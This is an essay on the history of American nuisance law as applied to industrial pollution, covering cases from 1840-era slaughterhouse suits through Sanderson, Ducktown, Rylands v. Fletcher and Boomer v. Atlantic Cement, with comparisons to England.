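The environmental historian Christine Rosen searched the standard index of American decisions for pollution cases under nuisance, watercourses and municipal corporations. She kept those from 1840 to 1864 in which someone complained expressly of foul air, foul water or noise from a business, and left out cases about mill ponds, diverted streams, blocked roads, explosions, farm stables and brothels. This left forty-six cases from eight states: seventeen from New York, eight each from Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, six from New Jersey, and a total of seven from Ohio, Illinois, California and Texas. Seven were public prosecutions and the rest were private suits.

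Fifteen of the cases concerned what Rosen calls the traditional nuisance trades, such as slaughterhouses, distilleries, tanneries, soap makers and works that boiled bones or melted fat. These businesses lost ten cases, won three and had mixed results in two. The other thirty-one cases involved newer industries, including textile mills, machine shops, smelters, chemical works and railroads. Rosen identifies six defeats among them, which she describes as exceptions, and two mixed results, so the newer industries won at most twenty-three cases.

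There are few cases, and printed reports are a poor sample of disputes because they leave out households that settled or could not afford a lawyer. Ten of the fifteen cases about traditional industries came from New York, compared with only seven of the thirty-one about newer industries. All six New Jersey cases concerned newer industries. Differences between states may therefore explain some of the contrast between the two groups.

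It does appear within New York, however. In 1848 the state's highest court rejected a slaughterhouse owner's objections to the form of a family's lawsuit and let the family keep $250 in damages. Four years later, another New York court required a farmer suing a sawmill over oil and sawdust in his brook to follow the "strict ancient practice".

### Slaughterhouses in a growing city

In *Catlin v. Valentine* (1842), neighbors asked the New York Court of Chancery to stop a slaughterhouse still under construction in a part of Manhattan where builders were putting up expensive houses. Valentine answered that the slaughterhouse would not be offensive, but the chancellor dismissed this as opinion. He held that a nuisance did not have to endanger health if it offended the senses and made life uncomfortable. He saw no real need to slaughter cattle there when butchers could use cheaper land in the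 unsettled parts of the city.

The order was temporary. Valentine could finish his building but could not use it as a slaughterhouse before the final hearing, where he could try to prove that slaughtering there would bother nobody. The chancellor thought it very unlikely that anyone would pay for the precautions needed to make the business harmless.

Valentine had arrived after the houses or along with them. In *Brady v. Weeks* (1848), the slaughterhouse had stood in a remote spot until the city grew out to it, and the people suing had built their houses right beside it. Paige said the only serious question in the case was whether it mattered that the slaughterhouse was there first, and he decided it for the householders. He reasoned that each continuation of a nuisance is a new nuisance, so it did not matter that the first one came before the houses. He added that such businesses should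 move to vacant ground as the city grew. He granted an injunction, though the defendants could still contest the nuisance at the final hearing. Weeks had built the slaughterhouse and leased it to a butcher, but he could still be sued.

The same principle applied a year later, when a hotel owner sued a soap boiler on Reade Street in Manhattan. Oakley's opinion for the court in *Howard v. Lee* (1849) held that disagreeable trades had to move away as the population spread.

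Public prosecutors got similar results. The defendant in *Commonwealth v. Van Sickle* (1845) had run a distillery in Philadelphia for more than thirty years and fed its waste to hundreds of pigs. He argued that people who had recently moved nearby had no just complaint. Judge Sergeant told the jury that nobody could occupy part of the city and declare it a "Golgotha", the biblical place of skulls, and that owners of city property were entitled to healthy air.

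In *Commonwealth v. Upton* (1856), Merrick gave the fullest answer to the argument that a business was there first. Upton had slaughtered animals in Fitchburg, Massachusetts, for more than twenty years before anyone built houses or a road nearby, and he claimed a right by prescription. Merrick replied that prescription requires a person to encroach on someone else for the whole period. While the surrounding land was empty, Upton had harmed nobody, so nobody could have stopped him and he had gained no right. Even if he had been committing a nuisance all along, no length of time could make a public nuisance lawful.

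Merrick's first argument fits poorly with *Williams v. Nelson*, where the same court let a mill owner gain a right by prescription even though the mill act had made his flooding lawful. But Nelson's neighbors could have claimed yearly damages at any time, whereas Upton's future neighbors had no claim to make.

The rule was hard on trades that had arrived before their neighbors. If a slaughterhouse lowered the price of twenty nearby lots from $1,000 to $700 each, buyers could pay $700, build houses and win an injunction that restored the lots' value. Together the buyers would gain $6,000, while the butcher would pay the whole cost of moving. In *Callender v. Marsh*, Chief Justice Parker had told a Boston householder that people who buy on a hillside should foresee street work and offer less. The law protected people who bought next to a slaughterhouse, even though they had much clearer warning.

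But a rule that favored the first arrival would have let one butcher control a wide ring of land he had never bought. Merrick doubted that an owner could use his property in a way that kept others from the proper enjoyment of theirs. In *Palmer v. Mulligan*, Justice Livingston had objected on much the same grounds to letting the first dam owner control the river.

A few traditional businesses did win. In *Dubois v. Budlong* (1863), neighbors in New York City wanted to close a slaughterhouse that also boiled offal. Witnesses testified that its owners used water freely and had adopted every known improvement, and that at least twenty similar establishments stood within four blocks. Judge Monell somewhat reluctantly refused to stop the business before trial. He accepted that slaughtering was presumptively a nuisance but found that the owners had produced enough evidence to overcome that presumption.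 He also noted that if he stopped the business and the owners later won, they would not be compensated for the stoppage.

### Fumes, noise and vibration

Neighbors of the newer industries seldom benefited from that presumption. In *Tichenor v. Wilson* (1849), a New Jersey farmer complained that gases from the Passaic Chemical Works were killing his plants, corroding his tools and nauseating his family. The owners admitted that the gases corroded metal but denied that they did serious harm. They said the gas was valuable to them and escaped only through accidents and storms. The chancellor refused an injunction because Tichenor had not shown a clear nuisance and irreparable injury. He also faulted Tichenor for waiting three and a half years to sue, whereas Van Sickle had lost his case in Philadelphia despite more than thirty years of pig keeping without complaint.

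Tichenor could still sue for damages. The chancellor had refused to let him close the works or charge the owners for permission to run them, but had not ruled that the fumes were lawful. Many of the plaintiffs in Rosen's second group were likewise refused an injunction but could still seek damages. In 1842, for example, Massachusetts judges told a cotton manufacturer that he should normally win a jury verdict against the calico printer polluting his water before asking for an injunction. The need to win a verdict first mattered most to people who could not afford two lawsuits.

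Charles Durant of Jersey City repeatedly sought legal relief from a five-story steam mill near his home. The mill ground coffee, spices and, according to the neighbors' complaint in *Davidson v. Isham* (1852), nauseous drugs. Its engine rattled the doors and windows of his two houses, which were connected to the mill by walls. A grand jury declined to indict the owners, and two trial juries refused him damages. He and several neighbors then asked for an injunction, but the chancellor would not grant one unless a court of law first found a nuisance. The chancellor also pointed out that the complainants shared a grievance over the fumes, but that the vibration affected only Durant and one other. The neighbors had cited *Catlin*, but a steam mill, unlike a slaughterhouse, was not presumptively a nuisance even in a crowded city.

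New Jersey's chancellor explained this distinction at greater length in *Wolcott v. Melick* (1856). The defendants planned a three-story factory in Trenton to make farm implements, with a twenty-horsepower steam engine driving lathes and a planing machine. It would stand 132 feet from Wolcott's house and 270 feet from the nearest of a row of cottages. A lower court had stopped the construction, but the chancellor let it go ahead. He knew of orders against breweries, tanneries, limekilns and smelting houses, but had found none against a factory like this. He compared the noise to that of shoemakers working with hand tools.

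He also gave economic reasons. Railroad depots and a canal were nearby, and he thought steam factories would raise land values more than small workshops and tenements. He accepted that the district would stop developing as a middle-class neighborhood. He also held that courts should not stop a nuisance before it existed, which is what the New York chancellor had done in *Catlin*.

Judges found noise difficult to rule on because every town was noisy and some sounds were welcome. In a Pennsylvania case from the 1850s about a railroad depot, Judge Hampton mentioned church bells, lowing cattle and the forge hammer, and concluded that the degree of annoyance that counted as a nuisance depended on the circumstances. The principle is sensible, but a depot where locomotives came and went all day was much louder than a village blacksmith. Hampton also feared that an injunction would set a precedent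 against every steam engine in the state and even against burning coal. Judges considered the wider effects of an injunction in this way much more often after the Civil War. Rosen (1993) follows this change up to 1906 in *Differing Perceptions of the Value of Pollution Abatement across Time and Place*.

Plaintiffs who won could still receive very little. A Baptist church in New York sued a railroad whose trains disturbed its Sunday services, and it received six cents because the trial judge had told the jury to award only a nominal sum. Justice Harris upheld the verdict and said that the growing number of corporations made it more important to hold them to the *sic utere* maxim.

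### Old habits or favoritism toward industry

Rosen thinks judges and juries had inherited their idea of pollution from a time before large factories. Americans had long found the stench of rotting blood and offal intolerable and thought it might carry disease, and colonial towns had pushed the trades that produced it to their outskirts. Smoke, hammering and dirty water, however, were part of ordinary life. When factories produced these on a much larger scale, many people did not recognize them as the same kind of harm as the stench. Rosen offers this explanation as an alternative both to the view that judges bent the law to help industry and to the work of William Novak and Peter Karsten, who found courts more willing to restrain industry.

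Her best evidence against simple favoritism is *Peck v. Elder* (1849). The Butchers' Melting Association had built an exceptionally large plant to melt the fat from all the animals slaughtered in New York City. The plant was modern, efficient and in a fairly remote district already full of similar businesses. A criminal court still convicted and fined the owners, and the civil court adopted the reasoning of *Catlin* against them. Judges who wanted above all to encourage growth would be expected to protect such a plant.

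Gasworks cases also support her argument. Making gas from coal smelled terrible, and neighbors often won damages even though the industry was new. In *Pottstown Gas Co. v. Murphy* (1861), a Pennsylvania gas company invoked the rule that public works need not pay for consequential damage. The court held that the rule covered only companies using the power of eminent domain, and upheld the judgment against the company.

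Her explanation is less convincing for fumes. The lead smelter in Blackstone's example did the same kind of damage to crops that Tichenor complained of. The chancellor in *Wolcott* himself listed smelting houses and dye houses among the businesses that courts had stopped. Judges who refused to act against chemical works and textile dyes were therefore passing over some of the precedents they had inherited, and habit alone does not explain why.

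The difficulty of proving harm explains some of these outcomes. Anyone who could smell a slaughterhouse could testify about it, but Seneca Lincoln, who farmed near a copper works in Norton, Massachusetts, had to show that copper in the water was damaging his crops. His scientist found copper in the grass, and the company's scientist testified that plants often contain copper naturally. Two of the three investigators appointed by the trial judge decided against Lincoln, a result they could have reached without much sympathy for industry, and the state's highest court let it stand in 1864.

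An injunction also harmed some businesses more than others. A butcher could move to an unsettled part of the city, where the chancellor in *Catlin* thought he could work without costly precautions, although he might end up farther from his customers. A railroad or a water-powered mill could hardly move. A judge who cared about growth could therefore close slaughterhouses and spare railroads without being inconsistent. This does not explain *Wolcott*, since the implement makers had not yet built their factory and could have chosen another lot. In both *Wolcott* and *Catlin*, the chancellor sided with the newer and more profitable use of the land. The chancellor in *Wolcott* expected industry to make the district more valuable, as the New York chancellor had expected good houses to do in Manhattan.

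Rosen found open arguments about economic growth in relatively few of the decisions, though judges may have considered growth without saying so. Paavola, by contrast, thinks that in river law the reasonable-use rule gradually weakened protection for older uses of water and made it easier for industry to dispose of waste. The Vermont tannery in *Snow v. Parsons* benefited from that rule, even though tanning was one of the oldest nuisance trades. Vermont is not among Rosen's eight states.

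Public prosecutions fit neither explanation well. Three of the seven in Rosen's collection were against newer businesses (an ironworks, a coal yard and a chemical works), and all three succeeded. The judges took the harm for granted and quickly dismissed technical defenses. Rosen suggests that strong local feeling supported the prosecutors. Three cases are too few to prove much, but they show that judges and juries could see coal dust and chemical fumes as nuisances when the complaint came from the state.

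### The end of public self-help

People annoyed by a public nuisance had once been able to remove it themselves, without a prosecutor. Blackstone wrote that any subject could do so, and more than a dozen American appellate decisions before 1858 repeated the rule, according to Meyer (2023) in *No Quixotry in Redress of Grievances*. They had to avoid a breach of the peace and destroy no more than necessary. If a court later found that there had been no nuisance, they had to pay for the damage.

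Crowds used this right against industry as well as against brothels and saloons. Between 1840 and 1842, residents of Kensington, near Philadelphia, repeatedly tore up newly laid railroad tracks and cited the state supreme court to justify it. People in Erie, Pennsylvania, did the same in the 1850s.

A case about liquor ended the right in Massachusetts. On July 8, 1856, two hundred women with hatchets went through Rockport's thirteen saloons, smashing bottles and kegs. An 1855 state law had declared liquor kept for illegal sale a common nuisance. James Brown, one of the saloonkeepers, sued Rachel Perkins, who had led the raid, and her husband. Chief Justice Shaw presided at the trial in May 1858 and told the jury that every person had a right to destroy such liquor, and Brown lost.

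The charge had consequences that Shaw may not have welcomed. Policemen in several Massachusetts towns began destroying liquor on the spot. A dam on the Concord River kept thousands of acres of meadow under water, and at a public meeting about it, the audience applauded a suggestion to breach the dam in the manner Shaw had approved. That September, a crowd on Staten Island burned down New York's quarantine hospital after moving the patients outside. The local board of health had declared the hospital a nuisance, and a judge dismissed the arson charges.

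In April 1859, Shaw and his colleagues ordered a new trial in *Brown v. Perkins*. Shaw now wrote that individuals could remove a public nuisance only if it obstructed their own rights, and that everyone else had to rely on legal process. He presented this as the true common-law rule. Meyer finds that the English cases supported him but that American precedent clearly contradicted him. Rhode Island's chief justice had stated the same rule a few months earlier, though he did not need it to decide his case, and a New York court agreed in 1861.

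Meyer attributes the change mainly to fear of mobs in a country close to civil war. The judges who led it were conservatives, while the strongest defenders of the right were radical Republicans who favored prohibition and opposed slavery. Protecting factories was at most a secondary purpose in 1859, but it soon became an open one. The Illinois Supreme Court warned in 1873 that a crowd might otherwise declare an expensive factory a nuisance and pull it down. Two years later the treatise writer Horace Wood, who had close ties to railroads, objected that anyone could wreck the machinery of a factory that gave off noxious vapors.

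Joel Bishop, an older and more eminent legal writer, protested for decades that the new rule was wrong. He argued that a man who cleared a dangerous obstruction from a road he never used could owe damages to the wrongdoer who had put it there. But state after state adopted Shaw's version. If a smelter was killing a farmer's crops, the farmer could still, in principle, remove the cause himself, but a townsman who only breathed the same smoke as everyone else now had to persuade a prosecutor to act.

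## Weighing industry against its neighbors in nuisance law since 1866

Judges in the antebellum pollution suits seldom openly compared a factory's value with the harm to its neighbors. After the Civil War, judges made this comparison much more often, and it could help a factory in two ways. A court could decide that the harm was not a nuisance, which left the neighbor with nothing. Or it could find a nuisance but refuse an injunction, which let the factory keep operating as long as it paid damages.

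Suppose smoke costs a farmer $100 a year, and the factory would have to spend $1,000 a year to prevent it. If the court finds no nuisance, the farmer bears the $100. If the court awards only damages, the factory pays the $100 and keeps emitting smoke. If the court grants an injunction, the factory must spend the $1,000 or buy the farmer's consent for some amount between $100 and $1,000. The factory saves far more by avoiding an injunction than by avoiding damages, but the farmer is left worse off only if he gets neither.

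### A planing mill in Philadelphia

In May 1867 a planing mill on Twenty-first Street in Philadelphia burned down. People with handsome houses nearby asked for an injunction against rebuilding it, complaining of smoke, noise and the danger of fire. A master, an official who heard the evidence for the court, agreed with them about the smoke and the danger of fire, and a single judge granted the injunction. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed it in *Rhodes v. Dunbar* (1868), with two judges dissenting.

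Chief Justice Thompson thought a taller chimney with netting could prevent most of the soot, which came from burning shavings and sawdust. If it did not, a court could forbid that fuel later. He considered the danger of fire too uncertain to count, because the new mill might never burn, or might burn without damaging anything else. If fear of fire were enough, he argued, neighbors could drive carpenters' shops, stables and cotton mills out of the city. He left open the possibility of stopping a store of gunpowder or nitroglycerine, since people cannot escape an explosion as they can a fire.

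These are good reasons for waiting to see how a new mill affects its neighbors, but Thompson also gave little weight to discomfort. He asked whether an owner should lose the use of his property because a laundress could not dry her washing as well or a housemaid had to dust more often. He wrote that such annoyances were "incident to a city residence". New York's chancellor, however, had held in *Catlin v. Valentine* that discomfort alone could make a slaughterhouse a nuisance.

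Pennsylvania's judges soon applied this attitude to a business that did visible damage. In *Huckenstine's Appeal*, decided in the early 1870s, they refused to stop a brick kiln that a neighbor said was damaging his vineyard and home. They described help from a court of equity as "not of right but of grace", and said that a judge should consider local customs and the character of the place. The place was a hillside above Pittsburgh, where the air was already smoky from coal. The neighbor could still sue for damages, but the next major case in the state was about whether a coal mine should have to pay even those.

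### Four rulings on Meadow Brook

In 1868 Mrs. Sanderson bought land in Scranton, Pennsylvania, largely because Meadow Brook ran through it. Her husband had followed the stream to its source and found the water pure. By 1870 they had built a house, a pond for fish and ice, and a cistern from which a water-driven pump supplied a tank in the attic.

The Pennsylvania Coal Company was mining two or three miles upstream. Water ran out of its tunnels into the brook, and engines pumped more from a deep shaft. The water looked clear but was acidic, and it killed the fish and the willows and ate through the pipes. By 1873 the household could not use it for domestic purposes, and in 1875 they stopped using it altogether.

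At the first trial, the judge dismissed the case after hearing only the Sandersons' evidence. He reasoned that a mine has to get rid of its water and that nobody had shown malice or carelessness, so the loss was *damnum absque injuria*, a loss without a legal remedy. Justice Woodward, in *Sanderson v. Pennsylvania Coal Co.* (1878), sent the case back for a jury trial. The company's lawyers had warned that more than a thousand collieries worked the same way and that the state's anthracite mines produced 20 million tons a year. Woodward agreed that juries should ignore trifling complaints against such an industry, but he wrote that where the injury was material, there had to be "one rule of law maintained for all men".

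A jury found for Mrs. Sanderson in October 1879, and the company lost its appeal. In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Sanderson* (1880), Justice Gordon rejected the argument that private rights must yield to an industry so important to the state. The company mined for its own profit, he wrote, and every lawful business benefits the public incidentally. A mine also needs roads, but nobody thought its owner could take a neighbor's land for one without paying. The company had offered to prove that mines in the region customarily drained into the nearest stream. Gordon answered that deep mining had begun within living memory, too recently to create a binding custom, and that this appeared to be the only colliery on Meadow Brook.

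Mrs. Sanderson had also appealed, because the trial judge had told the jurors that the amount of damages was up to them, whether six cents, $500 or $1,000, and that they could consider whether the extra water in the brook had benefited her. In 1883 Justice Trunkey held that the jury had to award her full loss, including the damage to her dams and pipes. Because the water was useless to her, the jury could not reduce the award on the ground that she now had more of it. He ordered a new trial.

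She ultimately lost the case because of this victory. The 1880 ruling had upheld her verdict, and she could have collected it. The new trial, in 1885, ended in another judgment for her, but it allowed the company to appeal once more.

In 1886 the court ruled for the company. Justice Clark, writing for the majority, admitted his "greatest reluctance" to reverse the court's earlier judgment in the same case. Gordon, Trunkey and Chief Justice Mercur dissented. All three had been on the court since the first appeal.

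Clark argued that the company had only made the natural use of coal land. It had put nothing into the water, he said, which left the mine in its natural state and ran downhill. He added that the coal could be mined only where it lay, and that no mine could work without draining. He counted the pumped water as natural too, because miners could reach the deeper seams only through a shaft. This is a very loose use of the word "natural." Woodward had pointed out that the water was harmless in the ground until the tunnels and shaft collected it and sent it toward the Sandersons.

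Clark also appealed to the size of the industry, which by then produced 30 million tons of anthracite and 70 million tons of bituminous coal a year in Pennsylvania. He called Mrs. Sanderson's loss a mere personal inconvenience and noted that Scranton had plenty of pure water from other sources. He wrote that "trifling inconveniences to particular persons" must sometimes give way to the needs of a great community. He added that people who bought land in a city built by coal knew that mine water affected or might affect its streams. That claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence that this brook was pure when the Sandersons bought their land. Woodward had said the colliery came after their house, though Clark dated its first tunnel to 1867 or 1868.

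His strongest argument was that if she won, every landowner on every stream in the coal districts could bring the same suit, juries could raise the damages until a mine gave up, and a court could order it to close. But awarding her damages did not commit the court to closing mines. In *Huckenstine's Appeal*, the same court had said that it could refuse an injunction whenever one would be unwise, so it could have made the company pay and let it keep mining. A charge of one cent a ton on the anthracite mines alone could have raised $300,000 a year to compensate people downstream.

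A farmer named Robb complained that the Carnegie company's coke ovens had harmed his crops, soil and home. The company cited Sanderson's case as a complete defense. In *Robb v. Carnegie Bros.* (1891), the Pennsylvania court took a middle course, upholding Robb's right to damages but saying it would not stop the ovens.

### How courts received the Sanderson rule

Other judges in Pennsylvania limited the 1886 decision nearly to its facts. In a case against a gas company, Justice Mitchell wrote that the decision covered only unavoidable damage from the proper use of land. In *Harvey v. Susquehanna Coal Co.*, the court refused to extend it to a coal company whose mining refuse washed downstream. The opinion quoted an earlier explanation that mine water had left no foreign material on Mrs. Sanderson's land and had not deprived her of its use. A farmer could therefore recover if a mine covered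 his field with coal dirt, but perhaps not if it ruined his drinking water.

Clark had left room for another exception when pollution threatened the community's health. In 1924 the Pennsylvania court relied on the public's interest when it ordered several mines to stop draining into a creek that supplied water to a railroad and nearby towns, though an individual landowner still had the weaker claim.

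Coal companies elsewhere tried to invoke the rule, including one in the Tennessee case of *H. B. Bowling Coal Co. v. Ruffner*. Illinois law was firmly against it. Under *Thomas v. Ohio Coal Co.* (1916), anyone who fouls a stream and damages a downstream owner is liable, even if the business is legitimate. Most states that considered the question also refused to give mines such a complete defense.

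### New York's brick kiln and pulp mill

In *Campbell v. Seaman* (1876), New York's highest court stopped a brickmaker whose business did much the same harm as Huckenstine's. The Campbells had a country house and ornamental grounds overlooking the Hudson. Seaman burned bricks with anthracite on neighboring land, and the sulfurous gas killed more than a hundred pines and spruces and injured grapevines and plum trees. The trial court put the damage at $500. Judge Robert Earl upheld an injunction, because money could not replace full-grown trees that the owners had planted for their own enjoyment.

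Earl also compared the two sides' losses. On little evidence, he inferred that the brickyard was not expensive and thought Seaman might use the land just as profitably for something else. Rosen notes that the yard made 3 to 4 million bricks a year at a good profit. A judge who weighs losses this loosely can reach almost any answer. Earl suggested he might have refused the injunction if it had threatened a much larger business.

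Rosen's *Differing Perceptions* shows how far the results depended on the state. She lists decisions from New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania between 1840 and 1906 in which judges weighed the defendant's losses from an injunction against the plaintiff's gains:

| | New York | New Jersey | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored an injunction | 4 (1842–1876) | 1 (1881) | 1 (1867) |
| Refused an injunction | 2 (1900, 1905) | 0 | 7 (1868–1896) |

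The numbers are small and leave out the many cases that judges decided without weighing costs. New York and New Jersey had far more injunction suits than Pennsylvania but about the same number decided by weighing costs, so judges in most of their cases made no such comparison.

The courts disagreed mainly about discomfort. Judges in New York and New Jersey treated lost sleep and bad air as serious harms, while Pennsylvania judges usually gave them no value unless the neighbor had also lost money. In *McCaffrey's Appeal* (1884), printing presses kept a household awake, damaged its members' health and lowered the value of the property. The trial judge compared the noise to waves breaking on a distant beach. Three years earlier, in *Demarest v. Hardham*, New Jersey's chancellor had ordered relief from a noisy business. Such noise was often cheap to prevent, and Rosen found that moving machines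 to another part of the floor was sometimes enough.

Rosen attributes Pennsylvania's record partly to its large companies, which could afford to appeal until they got the rule they wanted, as the coal company did in *Sanderson*. Pennsylvania's judges also owed their elections to a Republican Party closely tied to industry, while New Jersey's governors appointed judges from both parties. Both explanations are plausible but hard to test. In about a third of the cases, Rosen could not even guess which side was richer. In *Campbell*, at least, the neighbor was wealthy and the business fairly small.

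After 1900 New York and Pennsylvania began to switch positions. Two lower courts in New York refused injunctions against an electric company and a cement company because of the cost. In 1904 Pennsylvania's highest court rejected this kind of weighing in *Sullivan v. Jones and Laughlin Steel Co.*, a suit by householders over ore dust from blast furnaces. New York's highest court also rejected it in *Whalen v. Union Bag and Paper Co.* (1913).

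Robert Whalen farmed along a creek in Saratoga County. A pulp mill upstream, which had cost more than $1 million and employed 400 to 500 people, polluted the water. The trial court awarded him $312 a year and an injunction. An appeals court cut the damages to $100 a year and lifted the injunction, but the state's highest court restored the injunction. Judge Werner wrote that refusing relief because the farmer's loss was small would "deprive the poor litigant of his little property" and give it to people who were already rich.

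At 6 percent interest, $100 a year is worth about $1,667, a tiny fraction of what the mill had cost. Under the injunction, the company could still keep its million-dollar mill running by cleaning its waste, if that was possible, or by buying Whalen's consent, perhaps for much less than the mill was worth. Whalen could also have asked for far more than $1,667, which critics of injunctions regard as a kind of extortion.

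### The copper smelters at Ducktown

The Supreme Court of Tennessee took the opposite view in *Madison v. Ducktown Sulphur, Copper & Iron Co.* (1904). Two companies in the mountains near the Georgia border roasted copper ore on open piles of burning wood. The smoke destroyed timber and crops for miles around, and several families on small farms asked the court to stop it.

The smoke was undisputedly a nuisance, but Judge Neil refused an injunction because of the losses it would cause. He wrote that the farms were worth less than $1,000 in total, while the companies' property was worth nearly $2 million. About 12,000 people depended on the industry in a district that had once had 200, and the companies accounted for roughly half of the county's taxable property. One company had spent $200,000 on unsuccessful experiments to control the smoke, and there was no more remote place to move to. The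 farmers could recover damages, unlike Mrs. Sanderson, but they could not stop the smoke as Whalen could stop the pollution of his water.

Neil's comparison has the same weakness as the one the New York court rejected. If the farms were worth under $1,000, the companies could easily have bought them all, even at ten times the price. A better reason for refusing the injunction is that the smoke spread over many other farms, whose owners could have held out for a large share of the profits, as landowners around a mill pond might.

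The state of Georgia also sued the companies over the damage to its forests and orchards. In 1907 Justice Holmes held, in *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.*, that a state was entitled to an injunction without the balancing that a private suit might involve. The companies began capturing the sulfur and making it into sulfuric acid, which they sold to fertilizer makers. Within a few years, the smoke that Neil had thought unavoidable became a source of income. A court that weighs costs has to rely on the technology of the day, and ordering a company to pay a few poor farmers gives it little reason to improve that technology.

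### Exploding boilers and broken dams

Smoke and mine water did continuous harm that factory and mine owners knew about. Factories also caused sudden accidents, and the main question in those cases was whether an owner who had been careful had to pay.

The English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* arose after a textile manufacturer hired a contractor to build a reservoir. In 1860 the water broke through an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. Justice Blackburn ruled in 1866 that a person who brings onto his land anything likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". Lawyers call this strict liability, because the landowner is liable even if he was not negligent. When the House of Lords affirmed the decision in 1868, Lord Cairns limited it to "non-natural" uses of land.

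New York rejected the rule in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873). A paper company's steam boiler exploded because of a manufacturer's defect, flew onto Losee's land and damaged his buildings. Earl, who later wrote the opinion in *Campbell*, held that Losee had to prove the company negligent. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," he wrote, and each person gives up some rights in return for the benefits of living among them.

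Earl distinguished *Hay v. Cohoes Co.*, in which a canal company had to pay for blasting rocks into a neighbor's house, because that company had deliberately set off the explosion. A homeowner would have seen little difference between damage from blasted rock and damage from an exploding boiler.

The reciprocal benefit that Earl described is a better reason to share the cost of accidents than to leave it with one person. Suppose a state has 1,000 boilers and one explodes each year through nobody's fault, doing $5,000 of damage. Under strict liability, the owners could insure against it for about $5 a boiler. Under *Losee*, one neighbor loses $5,000, though he too might buy insurance.

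Clark quoted *Losee* at length when he ruled against Mrs. Sanderson, but it did not fit her case. *Losee* involved a boiler that exploded unexpectedly, whereas the coal company knew that acid water left its mine every day.

New Hampshire and New Jersey also rejected *Rylands* in the 1870s. But Massachusetts had accepted the rule in 1868 and Minnesota in 1872, and Shugerman (2000), in *The Floodgates of Strict Liability*, found that many states joined them between the mid-1880s and the early 1910s. By his count, fifteen states and the District of Columbia clearly accepted it, nine leaned toward it, five wavered, and only three consistently rejected it. For decades, scholars had thought that the rest of the country rejected it too.

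Shugerman thinks disasters were the main reason American courts adopted *Rylands*. In 1889 a poorly built dam above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, gave way and killed about 2,000 people. The lake behind it belonged to a private club whose members included Andrew Carnegie. Newspapers and lawyers believed, mostly wrongly, that the negligence rule prevented the victims from recovering anything, and two months later the *American Law Review* urged courts to adopt *Rylands*. Courts in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania had rejected *Rylands*, but all three reversed their position in the 1890s.

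The flood cannot explain the whole movement, since California and Iowa had already adopted the rule in 1886. California had suffered destructive floods, which people blamed on gold miners who washed away hillsides with jets of water. Shugerman considers other causes, including the growth of cities, the business cycle and populist politics, but finds that their timing or geography fits poorly. Populist states, for instance, were less receptive to *Rylands* than Republican ones. His count measures what judges approved in their opinions, not how often accident victims collected. It does show that around 1900, in most states that had considered the question, a careful factory owner could not safely assume that he owed nothing for an accident.

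### The English comparison

England industrialized under nuisance law that was often stricter on paper. *Appendix B*, a set of case summaries by the environmental advocacy group Probe International, reports that in 1851 an English court forbade brick burning that damaged a neighbor's garden or disturbed the people living there. In *St. Helen's Smelting Co. v. Tipping* (1865), the House of Lords upheld damages for a landowner whose trees suffered from a copper smelter. It thought people in an industrial town had to put up with some discomfort, but not material damage to their property. Thompson cited the decision in *Rhodes* to explain why city people must tolerate soot, while Woodward cited it in *Sanderson* to explain why a mine must pay.

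Historians disagree about how much nuisance law restrained English industry. Joel Brenner argued in 1974 that its effect was small, and John McLaren reached a similar conclusion in 1983. Pontin argues in *Nuisance Law and the Industrial Revolution* (2012) that it was a consistently strong restraint. Taller chimneys and longer drains carried pollution out of the towns and onto country estates, whose owners could afford to enforce their rights. In *The common law clean up of the 'workshop of the world'* (2013), he adds that injunctions led companies to spend many millions of pounds on cleaner technology.

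If Pontin is right, an injunction did not usually end an industry, contrary to what Clark and Neil had assumed. His evidence also suggests that the law worked best for rich landowners, who were not typical victims of pollution. Justice Paxson made a similar point in his 1878 dissent in *Sanderson*. He distrusted English precedents because the streams near English mines held choice fish that belonged to the nobility and gentry, whereas Pennsylvania's mining country had been a wilderness before mining began.

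English judges remained reluctant to let polluters pay damages instead of stopping. In *Shelfer v. City of London Electric Lighting Co.* (1895), the Court of Appeal said that damages should normally replace an injunction only when the injury was small, easy to value in money and adequately compensated by a small payment, and an injunction would be oppressive. The UK Supreme Court relaxed this approach in 2014.

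### Boomer v. Atlantic Cement and the present rule

New York followed *Whalen* until 1970. Atlantic Cement's plant near Albany covered its neighbors' property with dust and shook it with blasting. The company had invested more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The trial court found a nuisance and estimated the permanent damage to the neighbors' property at $185,000, but it refused to stop the plant.

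In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), New York's highest court acknowledged that *Whalen* entitled the neighbors to an injunction but declined to follow it. Judge Bergan rejected the idea of giving the company eighteen months to control its dust, because the whole cement industry would have to develop the technology and no single company could guarantee that it would be ready in time. He was also unwilling to let a private lawsuit set policy on air pollution. The court ordered an injunction that would end once the company paid permanent damages. After that, the neighbors and anyone who later bought their land would have to accept the dust.

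Judge Jasen, dissenting, wrote that the court was licensing a continuing wrong. He would have stopped the plant unless it controlled the dust within eighteen months, and he objected that the majority was letting a private company take rights in other people's land for its own profit. Landowners had made the same complaint about the mill acts, which also compensated them only for their loss. But the Massachusetts legislature had given mill owners this power, while in New York the judges themselves gave it to Atlantic Cement.

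Most American courts now follow something like the second of the two approaches and do not automatically grant an injunction to a landowner who proves a continuing nuisance. Under section 936 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a judge considers whether damages would be adequate, the relative hardship to each side, and the interests of the public and other people. Courts often still order a defendant to stop a nuisance if the defendant can do so at moderate cost. They are most likely to refuse when an injunction would close a valuable business to prevent a much smaller loss to the landowner.

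The older approach, under which the neighbor gets nothing, has also survived. In *Waschak v. Moffatt* (1954), gas from heaps of coal waste near Scranton blackened the paint on a family's house, and Pennsylvania's highest court overturned the jury's $1,250 award. Blumm (2020) writes in *A Dozen Landmark Nuisance Cases and Their Environmental Significance* that some courts have read the *Restatement* as allowing them to weigh an activity's value when deciding whether a nuisance exists at all. But another clause in the *Restatement* favors the neighbor, treating serious harm as a nuisance if the defendant could pay for it, and for similar harm to others, without having to shut down.

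Damages alone can now be a serious threat. In 2018 a North Carolina jury awarded the neighbors of a hog farm $473.5 million, which a state limit on punitive damages reduced to about $94 million. Federal and state permits control most industrial air pollution. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced federal nuisance suits over greenhouse gases from power plants. Suits under state law remain possible where no statute blocks them, and Blumm thinks landowners who bring them have reasonable prospects, especially before juries.

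## Historians' dispute over whether courts subsidized industry

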